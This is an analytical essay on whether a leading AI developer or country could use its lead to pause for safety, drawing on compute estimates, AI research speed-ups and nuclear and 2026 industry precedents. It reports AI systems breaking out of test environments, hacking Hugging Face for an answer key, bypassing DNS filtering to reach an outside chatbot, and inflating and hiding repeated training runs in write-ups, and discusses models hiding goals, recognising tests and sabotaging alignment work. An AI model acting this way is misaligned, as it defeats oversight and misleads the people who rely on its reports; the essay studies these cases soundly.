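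- Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to give Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power.
- Most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because of the risk that buyers will pass them on. Qualifying American-owned buyers are exempt.
- Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

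It is too early to know how well the rule works. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may move training to chips inside China and use foreign data centres to serve customers. That would further strain their limited domestic chip supply, but they would keep the chips they have already smuggled or bought.

New export controls would also do little to lengthen a pause that began soon, because a follower would mostly use chips it already had. In the main example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a six-month lead allows a 12-month pause. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months to the time it needs to catch up. Immediately slowing its own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months, and halving the rate at which it copies adds 2.9. Export controls therefore work best if they have been in force for years before the leader slows down, while better protection against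 copying can help sooner.

### Would slowing the United States also slow China?

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo calls much of Chinese progress "parasitic" on American progress and says the most effective way to slow China may be for the United States to slow itself. He suggests allowing American developers to spend only 20% of their compute on research and training, down from perhaps half now. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50% and let China catch up "a little bit", but stresses that he has not worked the idea out.

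If the follower copies any of the leader's current work, then by the formula, slowing the leader also slows the follower. But the leader keeps its lead only if the follower does nothing except copy. If half of China's progress came from copying and the United States slowed to half speed, China would still move at three-quarters of its previous speed.

Epoch AI's analysis gives good reasons to think that Chinese companies do much more than copy. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use far more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which would make little sense if they could take finished methods from American companies. Epoch AI also doubts that copying other companies' methods could by itself make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

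Chinese developers have stayed roughly the same distance behind with about a tenth of the compute, and copying is the most likely explanation for much of that. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute. On that assumption, a country with a tenth of the compute would do its own research at about 32% of the leader's speed. If it still keeps pace, up to two-thirds of its progress must come from copying or from using compute more efficiently.

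*Agreements Have a Clock* gives a higher figure in its main example, where 81% of the follower's progress comes from copying. But that figure is derived from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a follower about six months behind would need about 12 months to catch a stopped leader, so it cannot be evidence for the 12 months. It also implies that the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed, which under the square-root rule would mean the follower has less than a fiftieth of the leader's compute. A variant in which the leader has only about fourteen times as much compute is closer to the estimates for China. In that variant, copying supplies 61% of the follower's progress, and a six-month lead lasts 9.1 months after the leader stops.

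The leader could then pause completely for about one and a half times the length of its lead before losing it, so a lead of four to eight months would allow a pause of six to 12 months. This estimate could be too long if Chinese developers still have a large backlog of American ideas to use, or if they depend less on copying than their compute suggests.

Kokotajlo's rule would be easier to sustain than a full pause. Cutting research's share of compute from 50% to 20% would slow research by 37% under the square-root rule, near the middle of his range. If 60% of Chinese progress came from copying, and copying faded as the gap closed, an eight-month lead would fall to about five months after a year and eventually settle at about three. If none of it came from copying, the lead would disappear in less than two years. So his "little bit" is plausible, but it depends on how much of Chinese progress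 comes from copying, which nobody has measured directly.

His argument is little help to a company that slows down alone. Chinese developers can copy from any American company, so one company's pause would hardly slow them. The company's American rivals would catch up sooner than Chinese companies, because they have far more compute and need to copy less. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower with as much research compute as the leader makes up a six-month lead in 4.4 months, because research is speeding up.

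### What ordinary safety rules cost

Opponents of AI regulation often warn that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead. Alexander tests this claim against the laws that legislators were discussing, mainly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These require the biggest developers to publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, report serious dangers and protect whistleblowers.

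He starts with the cost of testing. METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities, have budgets that he estimates at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a large company to do similar work and assumes that training a model such as GPT-6 costs at least $25 billion, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1%. He adds another 1% for outside audits and for chips that report their location, which he expects safety advocates to ask for next.

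A 2% increase in the cost of training reduces a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold. If a tenfold advantage equals a lead of one to two years, the increase shortens that lead by three to six days. Even if Alexander's estimate is ten times too low and the rules add 20%, they would shorten the lead by only one to two months.

A six-month pause stops the leader's capabilities work altogether, however much compute the leader has. If followers keep working at full speed, it uses up six months of the lead, at least 30 times as much as the ordinary rules. Because testing and disclosure rules use up so little time, a leader can follow them even with a short lead, and the race with China is a poor argument against them. This does not show that a leader could pause and stay ahead. Alexander does not suggest that it does, and notes that most people who call for a pause want China to pause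 too.

Some safety rules might lengthen the lead. SB 53 requires developers to report how they protect unreleased weights from theft, and requiring chips to report their location would make smuggling harder. Preventing one theft that would have cut the lead from eight months to two would save six months, far more than complying with the rules takes.

### Why the same lead means more once AI does the research

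The calculations so far have treated every month of progress as the same amount. That will stop being true if AI systems take over most AI research. The same lead in months would then be a much larger gap in capability, as in Bostrom's example of a six-month lead.

The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* can be used to work out how much larger. It measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Going from 0 to 1 at full speed takes 18 months, with about 15 months spent on the first half of the scale and only three on the second. The next table compares a leader with a follower that takes the same path six months later.

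| Months since the leader reached 0 | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The lead is six months in every row, but the gap in capability grows sevenfold. If the leader stopped at month 18 and the follower stayed on the same path, the follower would still catch up six months later. After three of those months, it would have closed only 28% of the gap. A leader that judged its remaining time by comparing the two countries' models could easily think it had much more time than it did.

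The follower might also fall behind that path if companies with more compute can run more AI researchers, as Epoch AI expects. A pause could then last longer than six months. Distillation would also be less of a threat if the leader used its best models only for its own research. But stolen weights would be more valuable, because they would give the follower the AI researchers as well as their results.

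## Is a lead of several months long enough for the safety work?

Nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe, but the few published estimates are that it will take years, even with a lot of help from AI. A lead of four to eight months might allow a pause of six to 12 months. That would be enough only if alignment were easier than those estimates suggest, or if AI systems did most of the research very quickly. The leader would also need a way to tell that the work had succeeded.

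"The leader" here can be a country or a company. The examples use an eight-month pause, which no single company could currently count on. The safety work is alignment, while defenders can patch software with a much shorter head start.

### The case that months are too few

In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo said aligning a mind smarter than its makers would probably take more than a year. He thought even a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the research.

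His main reason is that the worst failures may be hidden. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing the faults. In 2026, for example, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key. Asked why developers could not keep learning from such incidents, Kokotajlo replied that a very capable model with the wrong goals might realise that its developers would object and hide those goals until it no longer needed to. The developers would see no failure until it was too late to correct.

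He also expects developers to have to repeat a lot of work. Methods may change several times between current AI and superintelligence, with each change involving many training runs, and developers may have to start again with a different design more than once. If a run takes three months, as Epoch AI assumes, repeating two would use six months of an eight-month pause.

The leader would also face a safety tax, meaning the extra time or other resources it takes to build AI safely. Kokotajlo compares it to the cost of the seat belts and airbags that a safe car needs. If safe training took 25% longer, a three-month run would need about three extra weeks. That is a small delay for one run, but it would recur on every run.

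More compute or better automation could reduce the second and third of these problems. They would help less with hidden failures, because a faster researcher still needs a way to find out that something is wrong. Kokotajlo's figure of more than a year is a judgement rather than a calculation from a list of tasks. He bases it partly on the observation that most hard things take longer than three months.

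The numerical estimates of how time affects the risk of catastrophe also come from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on humans under current conditions. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% if the United States and China agreed to delay superintelligence until 2040.

Eli Lifland's estimates for the group's five plans allow a rough calculation of how much each extra month helps. The government-led plan with sabotage gives two to three years and a 50% chance of avoiding an AI takeover, while an agreement gives about six years and a 72% chance. If time explained the whole difference, each extra year would add about five to seven percentage points, and eight months would add four or five. Early months may help more, since domestic regulation gives about five months more than the company-led plan and adds five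 points, or about eight points for eight months. But the plans differ in much besides time, so these figures may be too high. On Lifland's numbers, an eight-month pause is worth having but would leave most of the danger in place.

### The case that months could be enough

Alignment may be easier than Kokotajlo fears. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned". If the methods that produced those models kept working on stronger ones, the leader would mainly have to test its systems and fix particular faults, and months might be enough for that. However, evhub does not draw this conclusion and remains very worried about future models.

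Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the techniques that more or less work today might more or less work on AI systems at the level of top human experts, because those systems would still be fairly similar to current ones. Systems closer to superintelligence would act more independently, scheme more coherently and face more situations unlike their training. The optimistic case is therefore much stronger for a leader that wants to align human-level AI than for one that wants to go straight to superintelligence.

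The other hope is that AI systems will do the research. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* depends on this, and Kokotajlo accepts part of the argument. He finds it plausible that a billion aligned, human-level AI researchers, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could solve the problem in a few years. A supporter of a short pause could point out that each of them would do about 67 years of thinking in eight months.

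Kokotajlo still allows years for the work, partly because the AI systems doing the research have to be trustworthy before anyone can rely on their results. Alexander describes this as a bootstrapping problem. Before handing over most of the work, developers would have to use AI systems that might not be fully aligned to build ones that would do honest alignment research instead of faking it. That first stage might take up all of a short pause.

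### How much research fits into eight months

A simple formula shows how much a speed-up is worth. Suppose the leader pauses for T months, AI makes most of the research k times as fast, and a share f of the work stays at its old speed. The leader then completes

T / (f + (1 − f)/k)

months' worth of work at the old pace.

If AI speeds up everything fivefold, a pause of eight months yields 40 months of work. But some experiments take a long time to run, and people need time to review the results. If 40% of the work cannot go faster, the pause yields 8 / (0.4 + 0.6/5), or about 15 months. The next table covers other values.

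| Speed-up from AI | All work speeds up | 10% does not | 40% does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 40 months | 29 months | 15 months |
| 20 times | 160 months | 55 months | 19 months |
| 100 times | 800 months | 73 months | 20 months |

In the last column, even infinitely fast AI could not yield more than 20 months of work. A commenter on a post by Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes the same point about programming. If half of a job is work other than coding, and extra code cannot replace that work, faster coding can at most double the output. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists limited compute and the need for data from real-world experiments among the factors that could slow AI progress in this way.

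However, a leader could reduce the share of slow work by designing shorter experiments, running more of them at once, or training reviewers and building their tools before the pause begins. With only a fivefold speed-up, cutting the slow share from 40% to 10% raises the total from 15 months to 29. Increasing the speed-up from fivefold to a hundredfold while the slow share stays at 40% adds less than five months.

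The follower may also use AI systems as researchers. If they double its speed, it closes an eight-month gap in four months. If AI makes 60% of the leader's safety work five times faster and doesn't affect the other 40%, the leader would complete 7.7 months of work in those four months, slightly less than it would complete in eight months if neither side used AI. With the same speed-up, a leading company two months ahead of its closest rival would complete less than four months of work during its lead, even if the rival did not speed up.

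### How well AI does research now

The fivefold speed-up is an assumption, and outsiders would find it hard to establish the present figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

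*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test, in which Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a way of improving a language model after its main training. Each could use 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips but had no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method humans had recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

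Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared results after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task, Sol achieved 15%. That part also seemed to copy earlier techniques. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in their training data but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of SDPO from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it too but gave up after several bad results. So the models had trouble both finding a research idea and carrying one out.

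The write-ups are a bigger concern for alignment. Both Sol and Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both recognised in their transcripts that this would inflate their results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye conclude that a human would need to check all of the research carefully, which would increase the share of the work that AI doesn't speed up. If checking raised that share from 40% to 60%, an eight-month pause with a fivefold speed-up on the rest would yield 12 months of work instead of 15. The checkers in this study also had a score to look at, but they might have nothing comparable for a model that hides its goals.

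The study covers one invention, and other results are more encouraging. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), language models proposed ideas, a system ran them as experiments, and the models used the results to propose better ones. Within ten rounds, they found a post-training method that scored 69.4%, against 48.0% for a standard one. They also cut the time for a small pretraining task from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. But the models often soon stopped finding improvements. Reinforcement learning improved a model's average idea but not its best ones, because the model settled on simple ideas.

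AI therefore already helps most where a quick and reliable score exists. Some alignment work has such a score, such as making a model refuse dangerous requests more often, but the search for hidden goals mostly does not. Owen and Bye also stress that progress has been exceptionally fast. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, and a leader that paused then would have much better help than these models can give.

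### When to pause

A leader can use each month of its lead only once, so it has to decide whether to pause early or late. Suppose AI can speed up 60% of safety research, by a factor of 1.5 now and 5 later. An eight-month pause would then yield as much work as 10 months without AI if taken now, and about 15 if taken later. Researchers would also have only weaker systems to study during an early pause. If only half of what they learned applied to later systems, the early pause would yield five useful months.

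With these invented numbers, waiting triples the value of the pause. Some work cannot start early anyway, because part of a safety mechanism may depend on the details of the finished system, as Bostrom pointed out.

If developers delay stopping, the system may be able to deceive them or escape by the time they do. It could also sabotage the alignment research they would be relying on it to do, as Agent-4 appears to in *AI 2027*.

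The best time to pause is therefore probably when AI is as useful as it can be while people can still contain it. The US–China agreement in *AI 2040* follows this principle by pausing AI development at the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s and keeping the systems in guarded data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten, the connections out of these centres are so slow that copying the weights through them would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything the researchers' models do and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander does not think these precautions would contain a superintelligence, which is why the pause comes before one is built.

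The plan's most important feature is that the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. A leader acting alone could choose the same stopping point, but it could not pause indefinitely.

The leader would also have to recognise the stopping point when it came. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A leader that plans to stop at the last safe moment could easily miss it, and a delay of even a few weeks would matter more as research sped up. This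 is a good reason to stop somewhat early and to keep part of the lead for the second or third stop that Kokotajlo expects.

### How a leader would know that the work had succeeded

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows the kind of evidence a leader might have at the end of a pause. One of its central claims is that it is very unlikely that a model is severely misaligned in all its behaviour and nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, exercises in which it deliberately designed training to go wrong, a review of how it trained the new models, and tests of those models.

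Anthropic says each of these alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they do not all share the same weakness. One possible shared weakness is that models may recognise tests and behave better during them. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that models' abilities and inclinations change suddenly as they get larger.

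*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of this argument in October. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Because of examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

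This weakens the case for a plan that relies on a late pause. By then the models would be much more capable, so METR's main reason for thinking the risk low would no longer apply, and the leader would have to rely on the methods that METR doubted. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report, and a fuller investigation might have been more or less reassuring. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

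Passing a test is stronger evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models usually fail it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model has dangerous hidden goals, and its tests catch half of such models and never raise a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance falls to 0.15/0.85, or about 18%. If the tests caught nine dangerous models in ten, it would fall to about 4%. A leader might therefore gain more from using its pause to improve the tests than from training the model further to pass the existing ones. It would also need evidence that the better tests worked. It could try them on models it had deliberately made deceptive, but those might differ from a model that had become deceptive by accident.

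Public use also provides evidence about a model's risks, but a leader would lack that evidence for its strongest model if it kept the model inside the company during a pause. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the argument inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed partly because Opus 4.6 had by then been out for some time and nobody had reported it automating any key field.

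Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks the whole field lacks the science for such judgements. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has just taught the models to game them. Cotra also thinks it is hard to confidently limit the estimated risk even a few months ahead, because AI that improves itself might suddenly become far more powerful.

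Cotra proposes that companies and outside investigators publish much more of their evidence, so that other scientists can check it and rival developers can copy the methods that work. This would take time, so a leader would do better to start before it paused. Without accepted tests, its staff could disagree indefinitely about whether the model was safe, and the pause would probably end when the follower got close.

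## Have developers and states that were ahead held back?

Some leaders have held back, but only briefly and with little sacrifice. In 2026 one American AI company kept its strongest model from the public for about nine weeks, and another twice stopped part of its training for up to two weeks. The United States held a nuclear lead for years and did not slow down at all. Most plans based on a lead require the leader to give up months of capabilities work for safety, and none of these leaders did that.

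### The atomic bomb after Germany fell behind

About eight months before their first atomic test, the Allies learned that Germany was not close to building a bomb, but they continued at full speed. Bostrom, however, supposed that they would probably have built the bomb more slowly if they had known this.

In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos seized the papers of the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, writes in *Alsos* (1947) that the papers convinced him Germany had no atomic bomb and would not have one soon. The American-led Manhattan Project nevertheless tested a bomb on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered, and the United States used the weapon against Japan three weeks later.

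One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944 because Germany had abandoned its bomb program. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat recalls why others stayed. Most often, they were curious whether their calculations were right and wanted to see the test before debating the bomb's use. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. A few agreed that the work should have stopped but feared that leaving would hurt their careers.

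The Manhattan Project is an imperfect test of whether a leader will give up some of its lead for safety. The United States was still at war, it had already spent most of the project's roughly $2 billion, and there was no safety work that a pause would have allowed time for. But the project had begun out of fear of a German bomb, and by the time that fear had gone, the people involved had other reasons to finish. An AI company that discovered it was a year ahead would also have other reasons to continue, including its investors, its customers and a half-trained model.

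### The hydrogen bomb

The American decision on the hydrogen bomb is a better test of whether a state that is ahead will hold back, because the government debated for three months whether to build the bomb and its own scientific advisers told it not to.

The debate began because the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, much earlier than American intelligence expected. On 20 September, three weeks after the test but before analysts had confirmed it, the CIA still gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. A government that had planned a pause around the 1953 date would have expected almost four more years without a Soviet bomb after one had already been tested.

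At the end of October the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. It did so even though it gave such a programme a better than even chance of succeeding within five years. Six of the eight members present thought the United States should never build the weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed asking other countries to join in promising not to build it.

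Fermi and Rabi's proposal relied on the American lead. The United States could wait because, if another country broke the promise, it could probably detect that country's test and could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, answered that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to. President Harry Truman sided with them on 31 January 1950. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official who worked on the question, recounts in *The H-Bomb Decision* (1969) that Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon and, when his advisers said yes, replied that there was no choice. Fermi and Rabi's argument depended on how long the Russians would take and what the United States could do in the meantime, which Truman's question did not cover.

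Oppenheimer and others tried again to hold back the hydrogen bomb in 1952. A State Department panel that he chaired suggested postponing the first American test of the weapon so that the United States and the Soviet Union could discuss a ban on testing. A ban might have worked because neither country could be confident in a design it had never tested, and each could detect the other's large tests. The US government went ahead with the test three days before the presidential election.

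| Test | Date | Explosive power |
|---|---|---|
| First American two-stage hydrogen device ("Mike"), too large to use as a weapon | 1 November 1952 | about 10 megatons |
| Largest American pure fission bomb ("King") | 16 November 1952 | 0.5 megatons |
| First Soviet bomb with fusion fuel, a single-stage design | 12 August 1953 | 0.4 megatons |
| First Soviet two-stage hydrogen bomb | 22 November 1955 | 1.6 megatons |

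The American lead in hydrogen bombs was nine months if the 1953 Soviet bomb counts as one, and almost 37 months if only two-stage bombs count. Only the two-stage design could easily reach many megatons.

In *The Advisors* (1976), Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, considers what would have happened if the United States had followed the committee's advice and started in earnest only after the Soviet test of August 1953. Even on pessimistic assumptions, he thinks, the United States would have tested a two-stage bomb by late 1955 or early 1956, at about the same time as the Soviet Union or a few months later. Meanwhile, it would have had bombs like King and a far larger stockpile than the Soviet Union. The United States had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons in 1953, and the Soviet Union had perhaps 120.

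York's argument is convincing about how things turned out, but he knew the dates of the Soviet tests and Truman did not. Truman's advisers had just misjudged the timing of the Soviet atomic bomb by years. American restraint might also have failed to persuade Moscow to hold back. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, writes in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin's government would have taken an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness. If he is right, waiting would not have stopped the race, though it would have been fairly safe for the United States.

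In both nuclear cases, officials feared an enemy's weapon. A leader in AI may also have to fear its own system, which gives it a reason to slow down that Truman did not have.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Among the AI cases, Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview comes closest to a leader using its lead for safety. The model was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities and writing programs to exploit them. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave it to selected partners instead of releasing it publicly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders a "head start" and lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the partners.

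According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic had never before published a model card, its technical account of a model's abilities and risks, without also selling the model. The company announced no plans for a commercial release. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic had accidentally leaked the model's existence two weeks earlier.

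Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview soon found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years and another in the video software FFmpeg for 16, according to Particle News' *Anthropic unveils Claude Mythos Preview with partner only access under Project Glasswing*. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted Anthropic's reasoning that access should be restricted because the software industry needed time to prepare.

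Finding flaws was much faster than repairing them. When Anthropic published its technical account, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities, according to a company figure cited by the website Mostly Serious. Some defenders later used the time well, as the record number of fixes in Firefox shows. But how useful a head start is depends on how quickly thousands of maintainers can work, which Anthropic does not control.

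The public got nothing comparable to Mythos Preview until Fable 5 came out in June, about nine weeks after Anthropic's partners got access to that model and 15 weeks after the company's staff did. No other American company had publicly matched Mythos Preview by the end of May, so the delay was no longer than Anthropic's apparent lead.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project and $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, according to Particle News. Credits cost the company less than their face value, because customers pay more for a model than it costs to run. The lost sales are harder to estimate and may have been larger.

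Besides these costs, the restriction had a competitive benefit. Moonshot is accused of distilling Fable 5, and rivals could not easily do the same with a model they could not query. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public for nine weeks may therefore have protected Anthropic's lead. Anthropic also did not have to stop its own research. The case shows that a company in front will delay a release to help defenders, but it is weak evidence about whether the company would stop building the next model.

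### Anthropic's promise to pause

Six weeks before Glasswing, Anthropic withdrew the best-known promise by an AI developer to stop. Since 2023 it had described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a third version that omits this commitment.

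Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause already depended on what its rivals did. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version had a much broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards.

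Anthropic changed its policy mainly because of competition. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this had not yet happened, so it changed the policy in anticipation.

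Anthropic also had practical reasons for changing its policy. In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) explains that it could not tell whether some models had crossed its thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and by the time they ended, the company had more powerful models. Some safeguards that the old policy called for at higher levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The think tank RAND judged that its strictest security standard, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

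Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company's leadership thought it reasonably likely that its models would cross the policy's higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something with much the same effect. He did not think Anthropic should slow down that much. The old policy also distorted Anthropic's judgement, because declaring a model dangerous would have triggered requirements that the company could not meet.

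Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, though he thinks it possible that a few developers far ahead of all others would slow down somewhat. The new policy commits Anthropic to delaying development and deployment if two conditions hold. Anthropic must have, or be about to have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could take over, or enormously speed up, the work of large teams of leading researchers in important fields. It must also have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

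This is an explicit promise to use a lead to delay development, but Anthropic might never have to keep it. The leading American models of the past year stayed in front for a median of 47 days, and companies cannot see each other's unreleased work, so clear evidence that nobody else is close would be very hard to get. Anthropic also doesn't define "significant". If it were three months ahead and regarded a lead of under two months as insignificant, it would have to delay for only one month, assuming its rival kept up its speed. After that, it could continue even if it had not made the argument for safety.

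The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still contained the commitment, and by then the company had added that it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. Anthropic (2026) describes an earlier form of this addition, made in April, as clarifying a freedom the company already had.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, because the promise to pause had meant that going ahead with a dangerous model would do more damage to Anthropic's reputation, and a real pause would have been a powerful warning to governments. They came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic was unlikely to keep, and they valued the regular risk reports that the new version requires. They also pointed out that a company that blames competition for its choices should push harder for regulation.

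Others considered it a broken promise. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had said the policy bound the company. Another said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky answered he had always expected the policy to change fundamentally, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would bind itself.

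The dispute grew as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). By the organisers' count, more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. Anthropic had argued in February that pausing unilaterally could leave the world less safe.

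Anthropic is probably right that a long pause by one company would mostly let a rival take the lead. But its promise to pause mattered because it applied when keeping it would set the company back, and Anthropic withdrew it before that happened. It had met the policy's earlier requirements, in its own words, at "reasonable costs". Anthropic gave up this general commitment just as it was moving into the lead. Its staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February, the day the new policy took effect. Karnofsky had been pressing for the change for about a year, so the model is unlikely to have caused it.

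### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026, both times after its models had done things they were not supposed to do.

The first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face by an OpenAI model. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a different, unreleased model. OpenAI calls a model's hacking abilities critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were ready, as its own safety framework required.

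On 18 August OpenAI went further and announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company had stopped its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the Hugging Face attack and the Astra results as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards.

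The second pause began with a smaller incident on 20 September, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. An AI agent assigned to look up information could not reach a search engine. It found a weakness in the filtering of the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to contact a public chatbot outside the test environment. A monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

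OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and stopped them from using tools. It abandoned the training run in which the incident happened, even though that run already penalised the model for escaping. It planned a new run with more alignment work. ChatGPT and the company's other public services continued as normal.

OpenAI was also under outside pressure. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. Lawmakers, technical experts and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were already calling for AI companies to slow down. OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it expected to pause again.

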